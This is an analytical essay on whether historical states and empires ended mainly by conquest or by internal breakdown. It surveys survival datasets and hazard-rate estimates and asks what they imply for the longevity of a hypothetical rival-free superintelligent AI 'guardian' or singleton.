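# Did States Die by Conquest or from Within, and What Would That Mean for a Guardian Without Rivals?

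## Why would it matter whether states died by conquest or from within?

State death is the end of a state as an independent political unit. A state dies when another state conquers or absorbs it, when several powers partition it, when it breaks up, or when it joins a union by choice. Scholars of international relations often assumed that survival is a state's main goal, but Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, observed that none of them had systematically examined how often states die or why. According to Fazal's book *State Death*, the violent takeover of whole states has largely stopped since 1945. Coups, revolts and succession crises have continued, and they usually remove a country's government but leave the country in place.

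Few states or ruling families have lasted many centuries, whatever ended them. This matters to a debate about artificial intelligence, because some people hope for a guardian, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that would protect humanity from its worst dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records six chains of reasoning in which five speakers argue, roughly, that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI could neutralise such threats, and that AI is therefore more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. The dangers have no end date, so a guardian would have to last far longer than any government has. Should we expect it to fail, as governments do?

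One reply is that states had enemies and a worldwide guardian would not. If most states died by conquest, their short lives are a poor guide to how long a guardian that nobody can conquer would last. If most fell to their own generals, heirs and provinces, their short lives are a better guide and give more reason to doubt that the guardian would last.

Writers on dictatorship raised this question earlier. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2005), argued that if totalitarian regimes died young only by luck, and future ones could learn to avoid the same fate, they belong among the most important global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) notes that even the most successful of these regimes rarely survived more than a few decades, and that they tended to fall to internal resistance, war or the problem of succession. Of these causes, only war plainly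 requires a foreign enemy. Caplan's fear and the hope for a guardian rest on much the same idea, that an order with no outside rivals might last.

### Hazard and reference class

The hazard of an institution is its chance of ending in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. If T is the year it ends, the hazard in year t is P(T = t | T ≥ t). Hazards are more useful here than average lifespans because small yearly chances from different causes roughly add up. We can therefore subtract the part due to rivals and ask what would remain.

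Suppose, for illustration, that an institution has a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year. It lasts 200 years on average and has about a 0.7% chance of reaching a thousand. If its rivals disappeared and nothing else changed, that chance would rise to about 1% if rivals had accounted for a tenth of the risk, 8% if they had accounted for half, and 61% if they had accounted for nine tenths. The chance of lasting a thousand years therefore depends heavily on how much of the risk came from rivals. Over ten thousand years, though, even the nine-tenths case falls back to about 0.7%.

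A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case. States are an obvious class for a guardian because they also keep order over a territory. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares several other candidates. Biospheres seem to keep accumulating innovations, while the organisms in them grow for a time and then die. Large software systems become so tangled that someone eventually discards them and writes new ones from scratch. Firms appear to die at a rate that does not depend on their age, though older firms grow more slowly. Empires rise and fall. Hanson asks which of these global governance most resembles and leaves the answer open. The choice is even harder for a guardian because it would be both software and a kind of government.

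### What a singleton is

The claim that a guardian would have no rivals depends on its holding a particular position, for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term. A singleton, for Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He lists two powers among those it would have:

1. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether the threat is internal or external.
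2. It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

The concept of a singleton is wider than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship or, according to Bostrom, a self-enforcing moral code that everyone adopts. The concept is also stricter in one respect, since a government of the whole Earth would not qualify while independent space colonies were within reach. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. It might do little more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed by the people living under it. A guardian is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that protects humanity and is a singleton.

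The first power covers internal threats as well as external ones, so anything that fully has it is safe from overthrow by definition, and the history of how states died is irrelevant. The open question is whether a real system that reached the top would have that power and keep it. Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that a concentration of power could also become permanently stable if defence kept a lasting advantage over attack in a world with advanced AI.

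Permanence doesn't guarantee protection, though. Bostrom points out that when one state stagnates, its competitors may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy, but that a bad singleton would face none of this. A guardian without rivals could therefore fail at its task and stay in power, which is one reason to be exact about which kind of ending a historical statistic counts.

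### Four kinds of ending

The death of a state is the most complete kind of ending. On 24 October 1795 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to divide what earlier partitions had left of Poland. Russia took about half of the remaining land and the other two took about a quarter each, and Poland did not regain independence until the twentieth century, as EBSCO's *Third Partition of Poland* (2019) recounts.

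A regime is narrower than a state. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, define it as the set of rules essential for selecting political leaders and maintaining them in power. The rules may be informal, and where practice departs from the written constitution, the rules followed in practice are the ones that count. Regime breakdown is the end of those rules, whether or not the state survives. In their data set, the first French regime ends in 1789, when Louis XVI was still on the throne. A republic replaced the monarchy three years later, and the French state survived both changes.

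A dynasty can end without changing the rules of government. Elizabeth I of England died childless in 1603, and the crown passed from the Tudors to the Stuarts by inheritance. A ruler's removal can leave even the leadership group in place. Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end the secular regime he led. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) describes how Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same leadership group carried on under the same basic rules.

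| Event | State | Regime | Dynasty | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1603 | survived | survived | ended | died naturally |
| France, 1789 | survived | ended | survived | stayed |
| France, 1792 | survived | ended | lost the throne until 1814 | removed |
| Poland, 1795 | ended | ended | none (elected kings) | abdicated |
| Iran, 1941 | survived | disputed | survived | removed |
| Iran, 1979 | survived | ended | ended | removed |
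| Egypt, 1981 | survived | survived | none | killed |

The dispute over Iran's entry comes from a difference in method. Geddes, Wright and Frantz treat the country as having one regime from 1925 until the Shah's flight in 1979. Djuve and colleagues split the same years at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, which ousted the prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq. They make the second split because an elected prime minister with real power had governed before the coup and the Shah governed personally after it, though the monarchy persisted. Because of choices like this, the older data set has 487 regimes and democratic episodes across the countries and years that both cover, while the newer one has 925. An analyst could nearly double the apparent rate of breakdown by counting smaller changes of rules as substantial.

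Scholars also define state death differently. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, treats any set of state-like political entities that controls a populated territory as a state, with or without diplomatic recognition, and so counts Somalia in 1991 and Iraq in 2003 as deaths. Somalia fits the narrower definition poorly, since its government collapsed without another state taking over its foreign policy. Including Somalia lowers the share of deaths due to conquest, because its state collapsed from within, while including Iraq raises it, because a foreign invasion brought down the Iraqi state.

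None of these categories settles who or what ended a state or regime. On the newer coding, foreign armies ended a regime in Iran in 1941 but left the state in place, so a count of conquered states misses some of the harm that rivals do. In Montenegro the state did end, but whether it joined a larger one voluntarily is disputed. An assembly at Podgorica voted in November 1918 to join the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes, but Allied and Serbian forces had already occupied the country, and critics have long objected that the assembly represented too narrow a part of the population. Djuve and colleagues code the case as a directed transition, with foreign intervention by Serbia as the alternative, and record the controversy in their notes.

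### The argument from missing rivals

With these terms in place, the case for discounting history has four premises.

1. Past institutions had a certain hazard. This is false if the figure shifts so much with the definition of an ending, or with the period, that no single hazard carries over to a new case.
2. A share of that hazard came from external rivals. This is false if conquerors mostly finished off states that were about to collapse anyway.
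3. A singleton has no such rivals. This is false if an equal can arise after all, for instance from a distant colony, a second AI or a breakaway part of the guardian itself.
4. Removing rivals leaves the other dangers unchanged. This is false if outside enemies also affected how often states broke down inside.

Therefore the historical record overstates the risk that a singleton would fail.

The conclusion gives the direction of the error but not its size, so the true risk could still be high even if the record overstates it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime seeking permanent dominance would have to eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A regime without rivals would face no external competition, but it would still have to eliminate the other two.

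Unlike the others, the fourth premise can fail in either direction. Caplan thinks rivals caused some of the internal trouble in totalitarian states. A dictatorship that shares the world with freer countries has to expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and those leaders may lose faith in the system they inherit. If he is right, removing the rivals would also reduce the internal danger, and the record would overstate a singleton's risk by even more than the argument supposes. Hanson worries that removing rivals would instead increase the internal danger. As the threat of outside competition weakens, people in politics are freer to fight each other and pursue private advantage, and the whole system may decay.

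Decay could cancel the benefit of having no rivals by increasing the remaining dangers. If rivals accounted for half of the old hazard, those dangers would have to double. If rivals accounted for only a tenth, a rise of about 11% would be enough. A small share for conquest therefore weakens the argument in two ways, since there is less danger to remove and a modest increase in the other dangers cancels the gain.

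The list leaves out the assumption that a guardian brings no dangers that states never had. A state's hazard is the chance that one political unit ends while others carry on. Hanson describes global governance as a single point of failure, and Bostrom makes the same complaint about singletons in general. If a worldwide guardian can fail in ways no state could, its total risk might exceed the historical figure even if all four premises are true.

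## How long did states and empires last, and do the records say what ended them?

The argument from missing rivals begins with a figure for how often past institutions ended. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) examined 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. An empire's age seemed to make no difference to its chance of ending, so an empire in its two hundredth year was as likely to end that year as one in its twentieth.

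*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires, from Elam and Akkad in the third millennium BCE to the Third Reich. The average lifespan rose to 298 years, and half lasted more than 210, but an empire's risk of ending again looked the same at every age.

### What a constant hazard means

If the hazard never changes, lifespans follow an exponential distribution:

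P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the average lifespan and the yearly hazard is 1/τ. If τ is 300 years, a round figure, the hazard is about 0.33% a year at any age. Half of these empires end within 208 years, about 37% reach 300, and 3.6% reach 1,000. An empire that has lasted 500 years can expect to last another 300 on average, the same as a new one.

Ciliberti's data match this pattern well. An exponential distribution with his average would have a median of 207 years, against the 210 he observed, and a standard deviation equal to the average, against an observed 310. He also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the theoretical curve, and got a p-value of 0.71. As he notes, a high p-value only means that the data give no significant reason to reject the curve. This p-value is also slightly too high, because he set τ from the same data he tested.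 Correcting for this would lower it but leave it far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Do states age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to track how the risk of death changes with age. The pattern appeared in both collections of premodern polities they studied: the Mortality of States data set (MOROS), with 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists curate, with 291 polities.

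This ageing is mild compared with a person's. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) points out, so almost nobody lives much past a hundred. A state's risk stops rising after its first two centuries, and although it stays high, a few states last for a very long time. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a book that draws on MOROS, puts the average lifespan at 326 years. Some coverage, including Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), mistook the age at which the risk stops rising for the average lifespan.

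Part of the disagreement may be noise. Forty-one empires are too few to reveal a moderate rise in the risk of ending, and even 168 leave some doubt. If the risk rises and then levels off, the standard deviation of lifespans is smaller than their average. In Ciliberti's data it is slightly larger, which favours a constant risk, but this is largely because of two entries of around 2,000 years each, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India. Without them the average falls to 277 years and the standard deviation to roughly 250. Whether the data favour a constant or a gently rising risk therefore depends heavily on whether those two states were really continuous.

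The studies also count different things. Ciliberti's empires each have a ruling polity and at least one subordinate polity, while MOROS includes any state that governed territory beyond a single city. *Goliath's Curse* gives an average duration of only 155 years for empires larger than a million square kilometres. These empires had the fewest equals, so their short duration fits poorly with the idea that states last longer without rivals, although their size may have made them end sooner for other reasons.

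Lifespans also depend on where one state is taken to end and the next to begin. The data that Ciliberti used count the Roman and Byzantine empires as one entity and every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Splitting Rome and merging the dynasties would be just as reasonable, and would give different lifespans. In their BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp and his co-authors report that they still found the ageing pattern after excluding dynasties. Dynasties were an obvious possible explanation for it, since they tend to be short-lived and often fall apart over the succession.

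Dates cause similar problems. According to the same article, Byzantium could be said to have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided the empire's territory, or in the seventh century, when it lost much of its land to the Caliphate. Choosing 1204 over 1453 shortens its duration by 249 years, which is longer than Arbesman's average empire lasted. Scheffer and colleagues ran their analysis on both the upper and lower estimates to account for such disputes.

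The low risk found among young states may also partly reflect which states were counted. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) counts a polity as a state only if its institutions could function without the charisma of its ruler. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would struggle to meet that test, and leaving such cases out makes young states look safer than they were. This can't be the whole explanation, because Seshat follows its own rules and shows the same rise in risk with age, but short-lived states are probably under-recorded everywhere.

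These choices matter a lot over long periods. The table shows each average as a yearly hazard, assuming the hazard is constant.

| Source | Units | Average lifespan | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 ancient empires | 220 years | 0.45% | 1.1% |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | 298 years | 0.34% | 3.5% |
| Kemp | states | 326 years | 0.31% | 4.7% |
| Kemp | empires over 1 million km² | 155 years | 0.65% | 0.2% |

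The yearly hazards differ by a factor of about two, but the chances of lasting a thousand years differ by a factor of about thirty. I would not rely heavily on any one of these figures, but 300 years is a fair baseline for a large premodern state.

### Dates without causes

We can't tell from this how much of the 0.33% came from rivals. MOROS now covers more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021, and records when each began and ended. Kemp notes that an end date may mark the full collapse of a society's institutions, a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or only a change in the ruling elite, as when a Chinese warlord or a coup replaced one dynasty with another. He flagged the Chinese cases of this last kind, but he leaves the general coding of what each ending involved, and of its immediate and deeper reasons, to future work. In *Goliath's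 Curse* he adds that most states did not end in societal collapse. But a state can be conquered or overthrown without its society collapsing, so this doesn't show how many ended in each way.

So the MOROS figures combine state death with regime breakdown and the fall of dynasties. States themselves must have disappeared less often than these averages imply, though nobody can tell from the dates how much less often.

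Even perfect dates for every state that ever existed would not, alone, show whether conquest or internal breakdown ended more of them. If states face a 0.30% yearly risk of conquest and a 0.03% yearly risk of internal breakdown, their lifespans have the same spread as they would if the two risks were swapped. But removing rivals would make a state far safer in the first case than in the second.

People have still inferred causes from the shape of the hazard. Ciliberti connects the constant risk with the "Red Queen" effect from evolutionary biology. An empire competes with neighbours that are also adapting, so long experience never puts it ahead. This explanation would give rivals a large role. But the risk would also be constant if each succession carried the same small chance of civil war, without any foreign involvement.

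Scheffer and colleagues lean towards internal causes. They suggest that states may weaken with age through environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions, all of which can operate without an enemy. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, told Washington State University that external factors are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. This may well be right, and it would mean that conquest was sometimes only the last step in a longer decline. But the survival curves don't establish it, because a risk that rises for two centuries could also come from neighbours who need that long to grow strong or to combine against a newcomer. Scheffer himself proposed reduced resilience as only part of the cause, and Resource notes that the statistical pattern doesn't show why the states ended.

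### Two curves and two opposite causes

Unlike dates, territory shows how an empire fared before its end. But two recent studies that fitted equations to the size of empires over time disagreed about what brought them down. One attributed their fall to outside shocks and the other to the burden of their own administration.

Ciliberti measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, rescaled every lifespan to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the results. The average empire grew for the first 80% of its life and then shrank somewhat, but it was still large when it ended. Empires that lasted less than three centuries hardly shrank at all. His model for this has three parts:

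1. An empire expands along its borders at a rate proportional to its size.
2. Neighbouring states push back, in proportion to their size and its own.
3. Random events, independent of its size, add to or subtract from its territory.

If the random events cancel out on average, the model gives a logistic curve, which climbs and then flattens. That curve fits the short-lived empires well but misses the decline of the long-lived ones. Ciliberti infers that the random events must operate over more than a few centuries, and therefore that large empires more likely collapse because of a massive invasion, a major climate crisis or a natural catastrophe.

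This is a weak inference. A logistic curve never declines, so the model doesn't explain how any empire ends, and Ciliberti attributes the endings to the one term he left out. Nothing in the equation limits that term to external causes, and a disputed succession or a general's revolt would enter it in the same way as an invasion. Even if every empire did fall to a rare external shock, a state without rivals would still face the droughts and earthquakes that he lists alongside invasions.

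Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted a different equation to 14 empires:

dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))

Here x is territory, r is the rate of expansion, and t counts years from the peak. The exponential term starts small, cancels growth at the peak and then drives the empire into decline. The paper calls this term the "chronophage", or time-eater, and interprets it as the accumulating burden of administration and coordination. As evidence, it cites the growth of Britain's Colonial Service from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. It puts that growth at 5–7% a year, close to the 7% at which the burden grows in its fit for the British Empire.

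The match is interesting, but the term is only a function of time, so it would fit any force that grew steadily, including a hostile coalition. Four of the 14 cases are wartime empires that foreign armies defeated, and the equation fits Napoleonic France and Imperial Japan more closely than it fits Qing China. The authors reply that foreign resistance worked by raising an empire's internal costs. That may be true, but the fit can hardly show it. They also left out the Ottomans, Byzantium and Safavid Persia, partly because strong rivals shaped those empires' histories, so the sample already favours an internal explanation.

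Their treatment of sudden losses shifts the results in the same direction. Taagepera tended to record an empire's greatest extent just before a major contraction, which makes slow declines look abrupt, so they smoothed out several sharp drops. One was Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. But that drop was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822, and smoothing it made a secession look like gradual decay.

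### Records of crises

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes the Crisis Database, a separate collection by Seshat's researchers. It covers 168 historical crises (the match with Ciliberti's 168 empires is a coincidence) and codes whether each involved events such as conquest, civil war, fragmentation or assassination. For the end of the Western Han dynasty in 9 CE, when the regent Wang Mang took the throne, it marks uprising and assassination as present and conquest as absent. For the collapse of Tiwanaku in the Andes, it marks conquest as absent, and uprising and civil war as unknown.

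Counting these entries would not show what share of all states ended by conquest, because the entries are crises, and some states survived theirs. Chenla, in what is now Cambodia, split in two after a dynastic dispute in the early eighth century, but Seshat dates the polity's end to 825. The collection might also omit healthy states that a stronger neighbour conquered in a single campaign. Researchers cannot infer missing codes from the ones they have, because Hoyer and colleagues found that the consequences of crises were uncorrelated with one another.

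*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) separates internal collapse from annexation, but for simulated states. In its model, 30% of states collapsed from within, as growing populations used up the opportunities open to their elites, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. All of the largest empires collapsed from within, because few rivals were big enough to invade them. The model shows how conquest could end most ordinary states but rarely end the largest ones, though its percentages depend on the rules Bennett gave it. For real endings sorted by cause, we need narrower collections, such as Fazal's on state deaths and the one by Djuve and colleagues on regimes.

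## How large a share of state deaths came from conquest?

Fazal sorts state deaths by cause, but her definition limits which endings she includes. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses its authority over foreign policy to another state, which can happen through conquest, a long occupation, entry into a federation or dissolution. According to anonymous study notes on her 2004 article, posted on the website Knowt, there were 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, and 35 of them were violent. Conquest and occupation would then account for 70% of state deaths. The notes match the article's abstract on its main findings, but because they are an anonymous summary, a rough range of two thirds to three quarters is safer than an exact figure.

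Violent deaths include occupations that later ended. American troops occupied the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924, and the country counts as dead for those years. When a state returns, Fazal counts it as a new case, so the same country can die more than once.

The article's list of states comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of wars and the states that fought them. For the years before 1920, the project counts a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and hosted diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. For her 2007 book, Fazal loosened the diplomatic requirement. She searched British and French archives for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation, and counted any polity that met the population threshold and had signed one with either power. This added some states and gave many others an earlier starting date.

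In the book, Fazal finds that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. That is a much larger share than 50 deaths among 202 states, because the 202 include the many countries that became independent after 1945, when conquest was already rare.

### Why states between rivals died

Fazal used event-history analysis, the same family of methods that Scheffer and colleagues applied to premodern polities. Her version, the Cox model, multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each feature of a state:

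h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which is the hazard of a state without the feature, and x is 1 for a state that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't. The factor e^β is the hazard ratio, and a ratio of 2 means twice the risk. The baseline can take any shape, so the method works whether or not states age.

Fazal was most interested in a state's location. A buffer state lies between two rivals. Each rival would accept an independent buffer, but fears that the other will conquer it and gain its resources and position. Neither can credibly promise to hold back, so both have an incentive to strike first or to agree on a division. Poland, the buffer between Russia, Prussia and Austria, tried internal reforms and sought allies, but neither prevented the partitions.

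According to the study notes, buffer states had about 2.4 times the hazard of violent death that other states had, and about 3.1 times the hazard of death of any kind. If both ratios are right, the ratio for *peaceful* death must have been higher still, roughly five if about 70% of deaths were violent. This estimate is crude because it rests on only 15 peaceful deaths, but it suggests that rivals also helped cause many of them. A small state may well join a federation because it expects to be invaded if it refuses.

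Fazal found only a tenuous link between power and survival, although a long tradition in international relations holds that states survive by arming themselves and finding allies. One explanation is that many of the states that died had neighbours so strong that a somewhat larger army would not have saved them. The result gives some support to the argument from missing rivals, since it suggests that the danger to a state depended more on its neighbours than on its own weakness.

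Valeriano and Van Benthuysen found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death, and suggested instead that buffers may die more often because they have more such disputes. Lemke tested both ideas on a larger set of states in his chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025). He found strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous, but none that territorial disputes are the underlying cause. He also found that buffers lose more wars, which explains part of their higher risk. Both explanations trace the danger to other states, so the choice between them hardly affects the conquest share.

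### What the definition excludes

Most internal breakdowns, such as Somalia's collapse in 1991, don't transfer control of foreign policy to another state, so Fazal's data exclude them. Dissolution is the only internal form of state death she counts.

This division is old. The historian Norman Davies, in an essay also called *How States Die*, quotes John Locke's view that foreign force was "the usual and almost the only way" in which a commonwealth dissolves. Locke then described how governments dissolve from within. He could treat conquest as almost the only cause of a commonwealth's end because he had classed most internal failures as dissolutions of government.

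The effect on the share can be large. If another 50 states had collapsed internally since 1816 without losing control of their foreign policy to anyone, adding them would lower the violent share from 70% to 35%, even though the number of conquests would be the same.

The definition also affects the argument about a guardian in the other direction, because joining a union requires another state, just as conquest does. If we count every ending that required another state, the share rises from 70% towards 100%, excluding only the dissolutions. But a figure that high follows mostly from the definition, so it is poor evidence that institutions rarely fail from within.

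### The states missing from the older lists

The Correlates of War list contains 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219 for that year, according to *Before Colonization*, a review of their book in the Asian Review of Books. The difference comes mainly from the list's requirement that states have diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013) observed in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011* that this requirement excluded entire regional systems of states from the study of war and diplomacy.

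Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, raised the number of states in their dataset from 363 in the first version to 482 by lowering the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000 and searching more thoroughly. To be included, a state must also have autonomy over a specific population, and its sovereignty must be uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors.

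The codebook sorts endings into six types:

1. colonization by an overseas empire
2. conquest or annexation by another foreign power
3. voluntary unification
4. dissolution
5. partition by outside powers
6. other endings

A separate variable records whether people died violently in the process. An analyst could therefore calculate several conquest shares from the same data. The narrowest would count only the second type, and a broader one would add colonization and partition. A measure based on violence would leave out states that accepted colonial rule without a fight and include some that broke up in civil war.

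The codebook gives no totals for the six types. These details also cover only states of 1816–1920, primarily those absent from the Correlates of War list, so a complete tally would describe the colonial era much better than the period since.

The codebook does give an end date for each of the 120 entries that the second version added. Fifty-six ended between 1880 and 1914, when European empires divided most of Africa and completed their conquests in Southeast Asia. Only two lasted beyond 1914: the emirate of Jabal Shammar in Arabia, until 1921, and the Sultanate of Aussa in the Horn of Africa, until 1944. *Before Colonization* (2025), a Rorotoko feature in which the authors discuss their book, says the disappearance of these African and Asian states may be the largest state extinction in history.

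Non-European powers conquered states too. Ethiopia absorbed the small kingdoms of Gera, Gomma and Gumma, and Siam destroyed the kingdom of Vientiane in the late 1820s. For the missing-rivals argument, these deaths count alongside colonization because an outside power caused them. If outside powers caused most of the deaths among the several hundred states outside Europe, as seems likely, including those states would push the conquest share above Fazal's 70%.

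That higher share may deserve less weight, because many of these states lost their sovereignty but kept their institutions. The entry for Jaisalmer, in western India, ends in 1818, when its ruler accepted British protection, but his family continued to govern there until after Indian independence. If the question is how long an institution can keep working, Jaisalmer is closer to a survivor than a death. *Before Colonization* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2025) found that most states outside Europe ruled through highly autonomous vassals, and that sovereignty often overlapped. In such a system, a ruler could gain a new overlord without much change in how the country was run.

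The share also depends on the starting date. According to Asian Review of Books, a count beginning before 1816 would show the number of South Asian states rising sharply in the eighteenth century, as the Mughal Empire retreated. Suppose an empire breaks into twenty states and a foreign power later conquers them all. A list that starts after the breakup contains twenty conquests and no internal failure. A list that starts earlier adds only one breakup, so the conquest share is still 95%, even though the people living there saw one political order collapse from within and one fall to an invader.

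Small German states show a different difficulty. Duke Alexander Karl of Anhalt-Bernburg died childless in 1863, and his duchy passed to Anhalt-Dessau. The failure of succession was internal, but the state ended only because a neighbour had a claim to inherit it. Without that neighbour, the duchy would have had to find another ruler and might have lasted.

Nine of the added entries, again all German, end on the same day, 18 August 1866. These states had signed an alliance with Prussia that led to the North German Confederation. The unification was formally voluntary, but a small duchy had little choice about joining. The Prussian army had decisively defeated Austria at Königgrätz about six weeks earlier, and Prussia went on to annex Frankfurt, Hanover and other opponents outright.

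Breakups are easy to undercount. The codebook classifies Belarus's departure from the Soviet Union as secession because the larger state survived in altered form as Russia, but it classifies Hungary's separation from Austria-Hungary in 1918 as part of a dissolution because the empire ceased to exist. Under this rule, the end of the Soviet Union, probably the most important internal breakup of the late twentieth century, doesn't count as a state death.

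Even when a breakup does count, it adds one death and several births. In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues describe how Europe went from roughly sixty states in 1816 to about a third as many by 1914, after the unification of Italy and Germany. The trend then reversed as empires collapsed into smaller successor states. Because consolidation removes many states to make one large one, while a breakup removes at most one, a count that weights every state equally will make absorption look more common than breakup, even if both affect the same amount of territory.

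### States that nobody recognized

Lemke's wider definition adds unrecognized states, such as Somaliland and the Islamic State, which he calls territorial contenders. In *Territorial Contenders*, Lemke and Crabtree (2019) identified 187 of them inside the borders of 62 sovereign states. Their data contain 1,942 yearly observations, or about ten years per contender, so if these were states, they were short-lived. The average contender had about 9,000 troops and 1.5 million residents, and around 80% experienced conflict.

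Many contenders ended when the sovereign state defeated them. Whether those defeats were conquests depends on whether the contenders were states. If the Islamic State was a state, it fell to outside armies, much as Poland did. If it was a rebellion, its defeat was an internal episode in the history of Iraq and Syria. Treating such contenders as states rather than rebellions moves a large number of cases from the internal column to the external one.

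Lemke and Crabtree also found that civil wars are more likely to begin in countries with more contenders. When the number of contenders in a country rises from an average of 0.44 to 3, the estimated chance that a civil war begins goes from 2.5% to 17.7%. This link may be partly circular, because an armed group that holds territory against the government is already close to being in a civil war. But it shows why having no foreign enemies protects a state less than it might seem, since a rival army can form within its borders.

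For *How States Die*, Lemke extended the data on contenders back to 1810. He argues in the introduction that a fair test of theories about survival must include all forms of state death, including those that earlier studies left out. His categories include cases in which a contender replaces the government of the country it was fighting. In a review of the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch calls this reasonable but asks why a change of regime by a group without territory shouldn't count too. The question matters because, on Lemke's definition, a rebel army that holds a province before taking the capital would end a state, while officers who seize the same capital overnight would end only a government, even if they changed the country more.

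Lemke, like Fazal, found no relationship between a state's strength and its death, though he studied many more cases. He also found that states that won conflicts didn't survive longer, but Gleditsch reports that defeat does raise the risk of death in Lemke's data. These results are compatible if winners lived about as long as states that stayed out of war, and losers died sooner. War would then have put states at risk while doing little to help them survive, and a state with nobody to fight would have avoided that risk without giving up much.

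Lemke also compares contenders with recognized states to see whether recognition is associated with longer survival. Gleditsch thinks the findings as a whole fit the English school, which holds that states form a society with shared rules, better than realism, which explains survival mainly by power. If shared rules protected weak states, rivals protected these states as well as endangering them, and a count of conquests reflects only the danger.

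### Europe before 1790

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war drove the formation of European states. Expensive warfare favoured large states, which conquered smaller ones and used the gains to fight again. He estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Critics have replied that dynasties caused much of this consolidation by joining territories through inheritance and marriage.

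Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, tested the theory by matching maps of European states, drawn at five-year intervals, with a list of 346 interstate wars. On those maps the number of states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. This net loss of 48 doesn't tell us how many states died, because new ones also appeared. It gives each tiny principality the same weight as France, too, so the paper uses a measure of territorial concentration instead:

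C = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is state i's share of Europe's territory. C is the chance that two places picked at random lie in the same state, and it rose from 0.09 to 0.23 over the three centuries.

To see whether war drove territorial gains, Cederman and colleagues separated gains made during or just after a war between the two states involved from those made in peace. Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war, while France gained slightly more in peace than in war. The Habsburgs gained in both ways, with marriage more important early on and victories over the Ottomans more important later.

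The method probably understates the role of force. It counts territory that a state gave up under threat, without fighting, as lost in peace. It also counts Corsica, which France bought from Genoa in 1768, as a peaceful gain, although the Corsicans had been governing most of the island and French troops had to defeat them to take control.

The paper then applied a Cox model to state death, defined as a state's disappearance from the map within the next five years. War alone had only a weak association with death, and larger states were more likely to disappear than smaller ones. Tilly's theory predicts neither result. But when the model allowed the effect of size to differ between war and peace, small states died far more often than large ones in wartime, and the reverse was true in peacetime.

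Dynastic unions help to explain how a large state could vanish from the data in peacetime. The Habsburg lands in Austria disappear for a time in the middle of the sixteenth century because the maps show them as part of Castile during the union with Spain. The same ruler had inherited both, without any Spanish conquest of Austria.

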